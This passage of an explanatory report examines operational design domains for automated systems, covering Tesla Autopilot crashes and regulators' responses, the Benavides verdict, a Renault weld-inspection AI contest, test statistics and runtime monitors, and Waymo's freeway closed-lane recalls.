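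The evidence shows that the assumption "the driver remains attentive" will sometimes be false, so a hazard analysis has to include what happens when it is. Four crashes cannot show how often drivers stop paying attention, or whether Autopilot causes more crashes than it prevents. Answering those questions would require knowing how many miles people drive with Autopilot on each kind of road, and how often similar drivers crash without it.

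### A forward-looking analysis

The NTSB wanted NHTSA to carry out that analysis. NHTSA's own guidance calls for a "forward-looking risk analysis", meant to prevent serious injuries from a defect. The agency had investigated Autopilot after the Williston crash and closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect. According to the NTSB, NHTSA described Autopilot's ODD but did not work out the consequences if drivers kept using the system outside it. It also did not measure how many drivers were doing so.

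An invented example shows how an analyst could do such an analysis before anybody had died. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year on Autopilot, and 5% of those miles, or 50 million, are logged on roads with cross-traffic. Suppose also that once every 100,000 of those 50 million miles, another vehicle pulls out in a way that Autopilot cannot handle. Drivers then have to step in 500 times a year. If they fail to do so in one of every hundred cases, there are five crashes a year, or twenty once the fleet has quadrupled.

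How often drivers fail to step in is the least certain input. The share of miles driven outside the declared conditions is easier to estimate, because Tesla's cars recorded when Autopilot was on and Tesla collected a large amount of data from them. When the NTSB asked for studies of how drivers used the system, Tesla's lawyer answered that the company had no "data analysis on user habits" and relied on customer complaints, social media, service visits and similar sources.

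NHTSA's definition of misuse may also have limited which cases it considered, because it covers only drivers who understand a system's limits and deliberately ignore them. It excludes someone who borrows a Tesla, never sees the notice and turns on Autosteer on a road full of driveways. A carmaker can easily foresee this use, however, and a truck pulling out is as dangerous for this driver as for one who ignores the limits deliberately.

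### Why NHTSA declined to verify the limits

The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that makers of Level 2 systems had built in safeguards to keep them within their design conditions. In a letter of June 2020, NHTSA (2020) called this goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical, and unlikely to result in changes in available technologies". It gave these reasons:

- Operating conditions have many dimensions, including speed, road type, weather, lighting, traffic and the state of the road.
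- Driver-assistance systems rely on a fully attentive driver to manage those conditions, which is what separates them from automated driving.
- The systems on sale differ widely in what they do, how they interact with drivers and what safeguards they use.
- Makers can change a system after sale, including through wireless updates.
- US carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective and practicable. Writing one that covered every system on the market would be "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible".
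- Safeguards can obstruct tests of one another. If a system works only on mapped roads, testers cannot take the version on sale to a closed track to check its speed range or its behaviour in dangerous situations.

In the letter, NHTSA said it saw no practical way to develop a single method for all systems and all conditions. It said it could still act against any defect that posed an unreasonable risk, but that it had not found a defect investigation of Autopilot warranted at that time.

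These are good reasons not to attempt a universal test. It is hard to write a pass mark for "poor visibility" that suits every camera and radar. But the agency could have started with one condition, road type. To check whether a car restricts Autosteer to certain roads, a tester only has to drive it along an ordinary road with junctions and try to switch the feature on. That test would have covered the condition that was not met in Williston and Delray Beach. An update could change the result, but the tester could repeat the drive in an afternoon.

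A maker could also partly solve the problem with mapped roads by lending testers a car whose map includes the test track, although the testers would then have to confirm that the rest of its software matched the version on sale. The claim that verification would not change the technology is even weaker, since the letter itself discusses systems that work only on mapped roads. By February 2021, NTSB (2021) was rating the other carmakers' responses to its request for safeguards as acceptable and Tesla's as unacceptable. Verification might have changed little at those other companies, but Tesla had declined to act.

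NHTSA's reasoning, like Tesla's, relied on the driver being attentive. This is a weakness in both cases because drivers are sometimes distracted, and NHTSA had itself sponsored research into how quickly a car should prompt them when they are.

### What enforcement could have changed

A lock based on road type would have prevented Autosteer from engaging where the Williston and Delray Beach crashes happened. It might not have saved the two drivers, because the trucks would still have pulled out and the cars' emergency braking was not built to detect the side of a trailer. But both men would have had to steer, which would have made them more likely to watch the road.

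The lock would have made no difference in Culver City or Mountain View, where the road was suitable. It could also make drivers less careful on freeways, if they take being able to turn on Autopilot as a sign that the road is safe. Enforcing a domain therefore does not replace monitoring the driver. The 2018 Cadillac CT6 already tracked the position of the driver's head with a small infrared camera on the steering column. In Mountain View, a separate safeguard had also failed, because the energy-absorbing cushion in front of the barrier had been crushed in a crash 11 days earlier. The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it.

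Tesla's warnings were specific enough for a careful reader, but they did not distinguish the conditions that the software enforced from those it left to the driver. A better declaration would have done so:

> The car will engage Autosteer only on limited-access highways. It can miss faded lane lines, or a stationary vehicle revealed when the car ahead changes lanes, so you are responsible for watching for both. If you look away for more than a few seconds, the car will warn you. If you keep doing it, Autosteer will switch off for the rest of the trip.

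Tesla could not have printed this honestly without changing the car, because the 2018 software did not restrict Autosteer by road type or track where the driver was looking. An auditor can use such a text to request evidence for each condition. The maker should provide a test in which Autosteer refuses to engage or switches off if the car enforces the condition, or data on how often drivers notice in time that the condition is not met if it is left to them.

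### The recall and the inquiry into its remedy

NHTSA opened a new investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The investigation led to a recall of about two million cars in December 2023, nearly every Tesla on American roads. The defect was that Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse by drivers. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall and carried it out with a wireless software update.

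The update made alerts more prominent, added checks for drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It still let drivers use Autosteer on other roads.

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation and opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. It cited its own preliminary tests and crashes of cars that had received the update. It also noted that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and that drivers could easily reverse it. That part therefore still relied on the driver's judgement, which it was meant to check.

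The recall weakens NHTSA's 2020 argument, because the agency found one company's safeguards inadequate without needing a single method for every system. However, it reached that conclusion through a defect investigation after people had died, which is the sequence the NTSB had warned about.

### The Benavides verdict

A federal jury also considered the question of enforcement. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries. Roads with intersections were outside the conditions for using Autopilot that Tesla gave to drivers.

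McGee settled with Angulo and the Benavides family before the trial. On 1 August 2025, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), the jury returned its verdict against Tesla. The figures in Tesla North's *Tesla Appeals $243 Million Autopilot Crash Verdict* (2025) show how the total arose:

| Damages | Set by the jury | Owed by Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory, for the victims' losses | $129 million | $42.6 million (33%) |
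| Punitive, to punish and deter | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The plaintiffs argued much more than the jury decided. Their lawyer Adam Boumel said Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had released it before it was safe. In closing arguments, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*, lead lawyer Brett Schreiber said even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla's willingness to mislead people.

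The jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and most of the rest to McGee, and it awarded punitive damages against the company. The verdict does not show which arguments persuaded the jurors. It is not a ruling that the name "Autopilot" misled McGee, or that every carmaker must restrict its system to suitable roads.

Tesla blamed the driver alone. It has said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reported that the NTSB found a similar override in a later crash in Texas, where a Model 3 hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Restricting Autopilot by road type does not prevent drivers from pressing the accelerator, so the case for enforcement in the Key Largo crash depends on whether McGee would have reached for his phone if he had known that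 Autopilot was not steering.

Tesla asked the trial court to set the verdict aside, arguing that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". Insurance Journal reported that Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments.

Tesla's appeal is pending before the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and several outside groups filed briefs supporting the company in July 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) challenges only the $200 million in punitive damages, on the ground that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to throw out the whole judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, according to Electrek's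 *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that limit is based on Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) summarises the business lobby's brief, which argues that courts should not impose a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". A lock that confines driver assistance to suitable roads would presumably have counted as one in 2019. If the court accepts the Chamber's argument, a carmaker could declare a limit, leave drivers to observe it and defend itself by showing that most of its competitors did the same.

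## A weld-inspection model: writing operating conditions so they can be tested

NHTSA did not verify Autopilot's limits, partly because driving conditions have too many dimensions. The operating conditions of a camera on a car-body production line have far fewer. At the carmaker Renault, a human operator inspects the welds on each vehicle body, partly for legal reasons. In 2025 Confiance AI, a French research programme, held a public contest to automate some of this work. Entrants had to build a model that labels each photograph of a weld as OK (normal), KO (defective) or UNKNOWN. The operator then checks only the welds labelled KO or UNKNOWN, so the dangerous error is labelling a defective weld OK.

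In its contest announcement, *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, Confiance AI declared a numerical operational design domain (ODD) and told entrants to return UNKNOWN for any image outside it. Published accounts of this ODD disagree. The organisers described their tests in Confiance AI's *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol*. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), engineers at the train maker Alstom, later cited the contest as a simple example of an ODD.

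| Condition | Announcement | Test protocol | Alstom paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 60 to 140 "lumens" | Until the weld is no longer visible | A range, without figures |
| Rotation | −10° to +10° | −30° to +30° | −30° to +30° |
| Displacement | 5 mm, or about 100 pixels | 0 to 20 pixels on each axis | Up to 5 mm |
| Blur | "Variable" | Until the weld is no longer visible | Not listed |

The rotation tests went three times as far as the announced limit, but the displacement tests stopped well short of theirs. The largest test shift was 20 pixels on each axis, or 28 pixels diagonally, and every shift ran along the same diagonal. The brightness range is hard to test because it is given in lumens, which measure the light a lamp gives off. The contest's data files record brightness as a percentage, according to Confiance AI's *Dataset Description*.

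An engineer could test a declaration like this one, in which the brightness scale is a guess at what the organisers meant:

> The operating conditions are rotation from −30° to +30°, displacement of up to 5 mm in any direction, and an average pixel value (brightness) from 60 to 140 on a scale of 0 to 255. So far we have tested displacement only up to 1.4 mm, in one direction, and we have tested each condition separately.

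### One interval per condition

The simplest way to write an ODD is to give one interval for each attribute. With b for brightness, r for rotation in degrees and d for displacement in millimetres, a photograph is inside the domain if

60 ≤ b ≤ 140, −30 ≤ r ≤ 30 and 0 ≤ d ≤ 5.

Anyone on the production line can read the three intervals, and a few lines of code can check whether conditions fall within them. Together the intervals form a box, including corners where several conditions are at their limits at once. Testing may not have covered those corners.

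Suppose a weld runs 1,800 pixels across the middle of a picture that is 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high. A rotation of 30° raises one end to 450 pixels above the centre, which is still in the picture because the top edge is at 540. An upward shift of 100 pixels alone also keeps the weld in the picture. Together, the rotation and shift put that end at 550 pixels, outside the picture, so the model cannot detect a defect there even though both values are within their intervals.

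The contest's robustness tests would have missed this. Confiance AI scored blur, brightness, rotation and displacement separately, then took a weighted average of the four scores. Testing one attribute at a time follows a few lines through the middle of the box and misses the corners, where every attribute is at an extreme. The number of corners rises from eight with three attributes to 1,024 with ten. *AutoODD* (2025), which describes an automated search for a model's failures, similarly notes that when aircraft must detect each other, some failures may appear only under particular combinations of weather, lighting and background.

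Engineers can exclude a bad combination of operating conditions with an extra rule, such as "if rotation exceeds 20°, displacement must be below 2 mm". The European aviation regulator's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) allows for such dependencies. But writing these rules requires knowing which combinations are bad, and often nobody knows this for a trained model.

### Deriving the domain from data

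An alternative is to let recorded data determine the boundary. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each record as a point in space. A weld photograph would have three coordinates: brightness, rotation and displacement. Their method has six steps:

1. Set aside some of the in-domain records for calibration. Merge near-duplicates among the rest, so that a thousand photographs taken under identical conditions count once. The remaining points are the "anchors".
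2. Centre a bell-shaped function on each anchor. At a new point x, the function for anchor i has the value αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / wᵢₖ²), where k runs over the attributes and w is the width. The value is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. Set the widths from the data. Anchors with close neighbours get the widest functions, up to √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbours, where N is the number of anchors. For 1,000 anchors, that is 2.6 gaps. Isolated anchors get narrower functions.
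4. Combine the values into a single "affinity", α(x) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)). A point one width away from each of two anchors has an affinity of 1 − (1 − 0.61)² ≈ 0.85.
5. If there are records from conditions known to be outside the domain, narrow the most influential functions until the affinity at each of those records is below a chosen ceiling, such as 0.01.
6. Choose a threshold ζ using the calibration records. For a "false-exclusion budget" of 10%, at most one in ten future in-domain records should fall below it. A point is inside the domain if α(x) ≥ ζ.

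The resulting boundary can exclude a bad corner or a hole in the middle. To test this, Christensen and colleagues used data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and declared one region off limits. They compared their method with the convex hull, the shape formed by wrapping tightly around all the points. The hull wrongly accepted 55% of points from the forbidden region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once it had examples from that region.

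It made the opposite error, leaving out points that were inside the known ODD, far more often. With a 10% budget, the domain derived from 622,110 anchors for vertical manoeuvres contained only 59% of the test points inside the known ODD, and the domain for horizontal manoeuvres contained 46%. The budget covers only new records that resemble the old ones, whereas half the test points came from across the permitted ranges, including large areas with no recorded data. On a welding line, this error sends the operator a photograph that the model might have handled. That is safer than the reverse, but it could use up much of the time the model was meant to save.

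### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

Merging duplicates removes information that testers need about how often each condition occurs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with a model that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% when tested on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would get 90.7%.

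Wiesbrock proposes attaching probabilities to the ODD. For the weld model, an engineer would divide each attribute into classes, such as dim, normal and bright for lighting. Each combination of classes is a cell. Nobody could estimate a probability for every cell by hand, so the engineer estimates only how common each class is by itself and describes the main dependencies between attributes. For example, vibration that blurs a photograph may also displace the part. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations, and testers draw their cases in those proportions. Ideally, the engineer keeps subdividing until the failure rate is about the same throughout each cell, though Wiesbrock concedes that this can hardly be done systematically.

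The probabilities also make old test results more useful. If p is the share of real use that falls in a cell and f is the failure rate measured there, then

failure rate in use = Σ p · f, summed over all cells.

Suppose a weld model made one error on 500 photographs in normal light and 20 errors on 500 in dim light. Its raw failure rate is 2.1%. If only 5% of photographs on the production line are dim, the expected failure rate in use is 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.39%. This estimate is shaky, since nearly half of it depends on a single error. Weighting the rates this way also cannot supply a rate for a condition that nobody has tested.

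An average weighted by frequency can hide a serious problem in one group. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that may miss a person on a railway track at most once in 100 million cases. It could meet that target on average while missing people with dark skin twice as often as allowed, if it almost never misses people with light skin. The requirement therefore has to apply to each group separately. Renault considers some welds more critical than others, so the weld model needs a separate limit for each critical seam.

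### How many tests are enough

If the engineer divides brightness, rotation and displacement into ten bins each, there are 10³ = 1,000 cells. The contest dataset has about 22,800 photographs, or 23 per cell if evenly spread. But only about 500 show defective welds, so at least half the cells have no defective weld to test the model on.

With ten attributes, such as lens dirt, steel finish and camera angle, there are 10¹⁰ cells, or ten billion. The contest required entries to process a photograph in a twelfth of a second. At that speed, testing one photograph per cell would take 26 years, and someone would first have to take and label the photographs. Testing every combination is therefore realistic only for a handful of attributes or for coarse bins.

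Random sampling avoids this problem, because the number of tests needed to estimate an overall failure rate does not depend on the number of cells. If a model fails with probability p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 3/n rule for failure-free tests follows from this, because the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

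A model that catches all 500 defective welds in the contest dataset could therefore still miss up to 0.6% of defects. To show that it misses fewer than one in 10,000, testers would need to run it on 30,000 defective welds without a miss. In the larger collection described in the European Trustworthy AI Foundation's *Renault Welding inspection*, 1.4% of the welds are defective. At that rate, testers would have to photograph about 2.1 million welds to find 30,000 defective ones. The foundation requires that the model never label a defective weld OK, and no number of tests can establish that it never will.

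Railways have stricter targets. In the table that Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reproduce, the highest safety level allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours for each function. Showing this by testing alone would take 300 million failure-free hours, or about 34,000 years. Showing even the lowest level this way, fewer than one failure per 100,000 hours, would take 34 years.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing all 300 tests needed to show a rate below 1%. Testers can instead allow some failures and run more tests. They would need about 3,130 tests, by a formula that Wiesbrock gives, to distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 1% with a 5% risk of rejecting a good model and a 5% risk of accepting a bad one.

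All these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble use. Suppose a model catches every defect in 300 well-lit photographs, so the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. If 10% of defective welds on the line appear in dim photographs, and the model misses a fifth of those, its true miss rate is at least 2%. Testing more well-lit photographs would lower the bound and make it even more misleading. Using 300 photographs of the same ten welds would also make the bound misleading, because they are closer to ten independent tests than to 300. The contest organisers reserved a fifth of their dataset for the standard evaluation. That fifth resembles the rest of the dataset, but it may not resemble next year's production photographed with a new camera.

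### Runtime monitors and their errors

In weld inspection, a runtime monitor would replace the model's answer with UNKNOWN whenever a photograph is outside the domain. It can make two kinds of error: accepting a photograph from outside the domain or rejecting one from inside it. A stricter cutoff makes the first kind less common and the second more common.

Even a monitor that makes neither error does not catch every mistake, because a model can fail inside its domain and succeed outside it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, therefore distinguish three kinds of monitor, which they tried out on a model that finds runways in images. For weld inspection, they would work like this:

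- An ODD monitor checks the declared conditions, for example whether the weld is rotated by more than 30°.
- An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the photograph resembles the training data. It might reject a new type of steel that nobody thought to mention in the ODD.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs in the model's internal states or outputs that it is about to be wrong, such as nearly equal scores for OK and KO.

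The German Aerospace Center tested in-flight monitoring of a model for detecting people on an air taxi's landing site (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*). The tests used a six-rotor drone in place of the taxi and mannequins in place of people. The operational design domain (ODD) covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds of up to 10 metres per second and camera angles within 10° of vertical, inside a fenced-off area of an airfield. The researchers labelled 587 of the 6,993 images from twelve flights.

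| Images counted | Precision (detections that were correct) | Recall (mannequins found) |
|---|---|---|
| All flights | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Inside the ODD only | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The declared limits clearly separated easier images from harder ones. But the detector's error rates do not show how often the monitor was wrong or how many correct detections it would have discarded. The size of the improvement also depends on the flight plan, since six of the twelve flights were designed to break the altitude, speed or camera limits. Inside the ODD, the detector still missed 13% of the mannequins, which is far too many for a landing decision.

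On the last flight, Torens and colleagues covered the lens with three layers of transparent tape to imitate blur. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a measure of contrast) barely changed, but the share of edges in the image fell from at least 0.1 without the tape to at most 0.01 with it, so any cutoff between those values would have sorted these images perfectly. A weld monitor could use the same measure, but its cutoff would have to handle harder cases than three layers of tape, such as a slightly greasy lens.

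The right cutoff depends on what each error costs. Confiance AI published these penalties for the contest:

| Weld | Labelled OK | Labelled KO | Labelled UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 3,000 | 26.4 | 41 |
| Normal | 0.4 | 30 | 20 |

Suppose 200 of 10,000 photographs are outside the domain, 1.4% of all welds are defective, and the model labels everything outside the domain OK. Each of those 200 photographs then carries an average penalty of 42 points, compared with 20 if it goes to the operator. A monitor that wrongly accepts 4.2% of them, the rate in the collision-avoidance experiment, reduces the total penalty by about 4,200 points. If it also rejects 10% of the 9,800 photographs inside the domain, the operator checks 980 of them unnecessarily, which adds about 19,100 points, so the factory would be better off without the monitor. The monitor would reduce the total penalty only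 if it rejected fewer than about 2.2% of the photographs inside the domain.

If the penalty for a missed defect were 30,000 points instead of 3,000, the same monitor would save about 77,000 points and would easily be worth having. The person who sets the cutoff therefore needs to know the assumed penalty, and the declaration should state it. *Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images Through Class-Conditional Conformal Learning* takes a similar approach to a weld model's uncertain predictions. The model outputs "uncertain" when its confidence is low, and a second step weighs the penalties to keep it from doing this too often.

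### Conditions that resist measurement

The contest organisers had a numerical measure of blur for every photograph but did not use it to define the ODD. Under Confiance AI's *FAQ*, a photograph is too blurred, too dark or too bright when the human eye can no longer see the state of the weld. When an entrant asked about one dim photograph, the organisers called it ambiguous and said it was probably just outside the ODD.

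This rule is reasonable for a contest, but software cannot apply it directly. It also depends on what a person can see, and a model may fail on a photograph that a person can read easily. The organisers scored the entrants' monitors on images chosen to be unambiguous, either clearly visible or severely degraded. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how a monitor performs on borderline photographs, where it is most likely to be wrong.

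A maker could turn the rule into a number by asking several inspectors to judge a few hundred photographs across the range of blur. The declared limit would be the blur reading at which, say, 95% of the inspectors can still judge the weld. The maker would then test the model just inside that limit. This works because blur varies along one scale. Setting a limit this way is much harder for an obstruction in front of the weld, which matters only if it covers a part the inspector needs to see, and harder still for the questions people ask a language model.

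Deriving the limits from data avoids such judgements, but the result may only describe the training set. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows where data are dense, not where the system is safe. If the camera had a dirty lens throughout data collection, photographs taken through a dirty lens would be inside the domain, even if the dirt hid defects. If nobody took photographs on the night shift, night-time conditions might be outside it, even if the model could handle them. Testing the model on photographs from the same collection would reveal neither problem.

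Christensen and colleagues intend the method to supplement expert judgement. Production engineers could write down the conditions they expect on the line before they see the data-derived domain, then compare their list with it. If they expect a condition that the data do not cover, such as the night shift, the maker can collect more photographs or exclude the condition. If the data include a condition that the engineers did not expect, such as a dirty lens, someone should look at the photographs and find out why before the model goes into service.

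## Waymo on freeways: hazards inside the declared domain

A freeway inside a declared domain can change when a road crew closes lanes. In 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly drove into closed lanes and construction zones on freeways, including freeways inside the domain that Waymo had declared for California. The cars have no driver and Waymo plans every trip, so the company can keep them off a road by not sending them there, whereas Tesla had left that decision to the driver.

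### How Waymo states its domain

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), its declaration for California as of August 2026, sets few limits:

| Attribute | Declared domain |
|---|---|
| Roads | All types, including freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
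| Time | All hours |
| Area | The parts of California shaded on two maps |

The list does not include construction zones, closed lanes, floods or police officers directing traffic. Waymo reserves the right to change its cars' "operating parameters", for example by keeping them away from certain road features or out of certain weather. Waymo states that if a car meets conditions outside those parameters, the software can reach a "minimal risk condition", which generally means stopping somewhere safe.

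Waymo therefore has a broad domain that regulators approve and a narrower one that it sets itself and can change from day to day. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the broad description, freeways included, in March 2025, but Waymo did not offer freeway rides to the public until November.

### The argument for freeway service

Waymo's freeway service began on 12 November 2025 in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It ran around the clock and was offered first to riders who had opted in to new features, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* reported that nine days later the DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area to cover the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California.

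Waymo's public safety argument relied mostly on experience. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reported "millions of miles" of freeway testing with employees and guests. Waymo had also used closed courses and simulation to prepare for rare events such as complex merges, motorcyclists riding between lanes and malfunctions at high speed. The company said in KGO-TV's *Waymo self-driving cars to hit Los Angeles, San Francisco Bay Area* that it had made "extensive operational preparation" and worked closely with safety officials.

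Mileage is good evidence about common events but weak evidence about rare ones. In an invented example, a car meets a closed lane once every 50,000 freeway miles. Five million test miles would include 100 closures, and even if the car handled all of them correctly, its failure rate could still be nearly 3%. A fleet that drives 100,000 freeway miles a day would meet two closures a day, and at that failure rate one of its cars would enter a closed lane about every 17 days.

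In April 2026, a year after approving Waymo's freeway domain, the California DMV approved rules that call for a fuller argument. The rules require "a structured safety case" for a permit, according to Fredly (2026), in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

### The spring events and the June recall

The first events were in Phoenix, where Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Road crews had planned these closures. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered an active construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided on a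 recall.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, covers 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation driving system. Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect, which could cause a car to enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed. This could happen because the software failed to recognise the zone, because it was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The filing mentions no collision.

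Waymo's new software was meant to recognise construction zones more reliably, give them higher priority and slow the car if it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to catch planned closures and let remote staff do more for a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on 16 June, resumed freeway service on 25 June and finished the installation by 29 June. In Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*, the company described the problem as "an area of improvement".

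### The November ban and recalls

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Waymo records eight events in closed freeway lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo updates its software to reduce exposure to closed lanes; a car tries to pass police on Interstate 280 |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter freeway lanes that crews have closed with cones |
| 11 November | The DMV's order barring Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways takes effect |
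| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls |

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) report the closed-lane events from the November recall filing. According to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026), the DMV said three cars entered a closure near Burlingame on 5 November. This may be one of the events in the filing, although the dates differ.

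A Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past a police traffic break and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, a patrol car turns on its lights and weaves slowly across every lane to hold traffic back while crews clear debris or a crash.

The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because cars kept entering zones where people were working. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department added that the new incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents of 18 May. The DMV's order covered only California, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in all its markets.

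The two recalls cover 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems, according to Rivers. One is for "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, as quoted by Wilkins. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a remedy. The other concerns police and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that this recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but the officer was then temporarily obstructed. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

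Waymo told reporters that the recalls were "standard steps" in its safety approach and that the closed-lane events had caused no collisions or injuries. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* also cites Waymo's figures of 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Those figures average over all its miles with passengers and no driver, so they could be accurate even if the cars handle closed lanes badly. The two filings describe at least 24 entries into closed lanes, and 24 entries without a collision are too few to rule out a collision rate as high as one in eight.

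### The road, its condition and the car's knowledge

Whether a trip stays inside a domain depends on three questions:

- **Is the road in the domain?** A map can answer this before the trip starts.
- **Is the road's present condition in the domain?** This takes current information, such as a list of tonight's closures or a weather report.
- **Can the vehicle tell?** This depends on what its sensors detect and how its software interprets the scene.

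Waymo's declaration answers the first question well for California, where the answer was yes for each of the events on Bay Area freeways. The declaration's maps don't include the Phoenix freeways, though Waymo had chosen to offer rides there. The declaration doesn't settle the second question, because a closed lane could count either as part of "all roadway types" or as a condition outside the operating parameters. The cars behaved wrongly on either reading, because they drove at speed through places where they should have driven with great care or not at all.

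The remedy depends on the hazard. Highway agencies know about planned closures in advance, so Waymo can route around them even if a car would miss the signs. Nobody publishes a list of traffic breaks, so the car has to recognise them itself. An officer who gives an instruction and then steps behind a truck is harder still, because the car has to retain the instruction after it loses sight of the officer.

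A car must also respond correctly to the hazards it detects. In May, Waymo had recalled its cars because of a fault involving flooded roads. According to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on faster roads might detect a flooded lane it could not cross and slow down without stopping. The software had a similar fault in construction zones, where it prioritized the wrong things.

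Waymo could have covered all this in its declaration:

> Our cars drive on freeways in the mapped area, but not in lanes or on ramps that signs, cones or police have closed. We check each route against lists of planned closures. The car must detect other closures itself, and in our tests it did so in __ of __ cases. If it enters a closed lane or ramp by mistake, it slows down and contacts our staff.

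To supply the missing figures, Waymo would have had to count closures instead of miles. Regulators could then have asked for more tests before the first passenger rode on a freeway. More testing might not have prevented the spring events, since a car can pass a hundred staged closures and still misread a real one. But the count would have given the DMV a figure to compare with the results after the June update.

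### ISO 21448: known and unknown scenarios

The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera and its software may work exactly as their makers built them and still be inadequate for a particular scene. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. These examples are a plausible sorting of Waymo's scenarios:

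| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hazardous** | Ordinary freeway traffic | An odd scene that the car would handle correctly, though nobody has tried it |
| **Hazardous** | Ramp closure signs, after the April events | A gap between cones that looks like a way around another hazard, before 18 May |

Developers reduce known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its use. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation, road tests and monitoring in service. ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low, but it doesn't require developers to find every hazardous scenario before release, which would be impossible.

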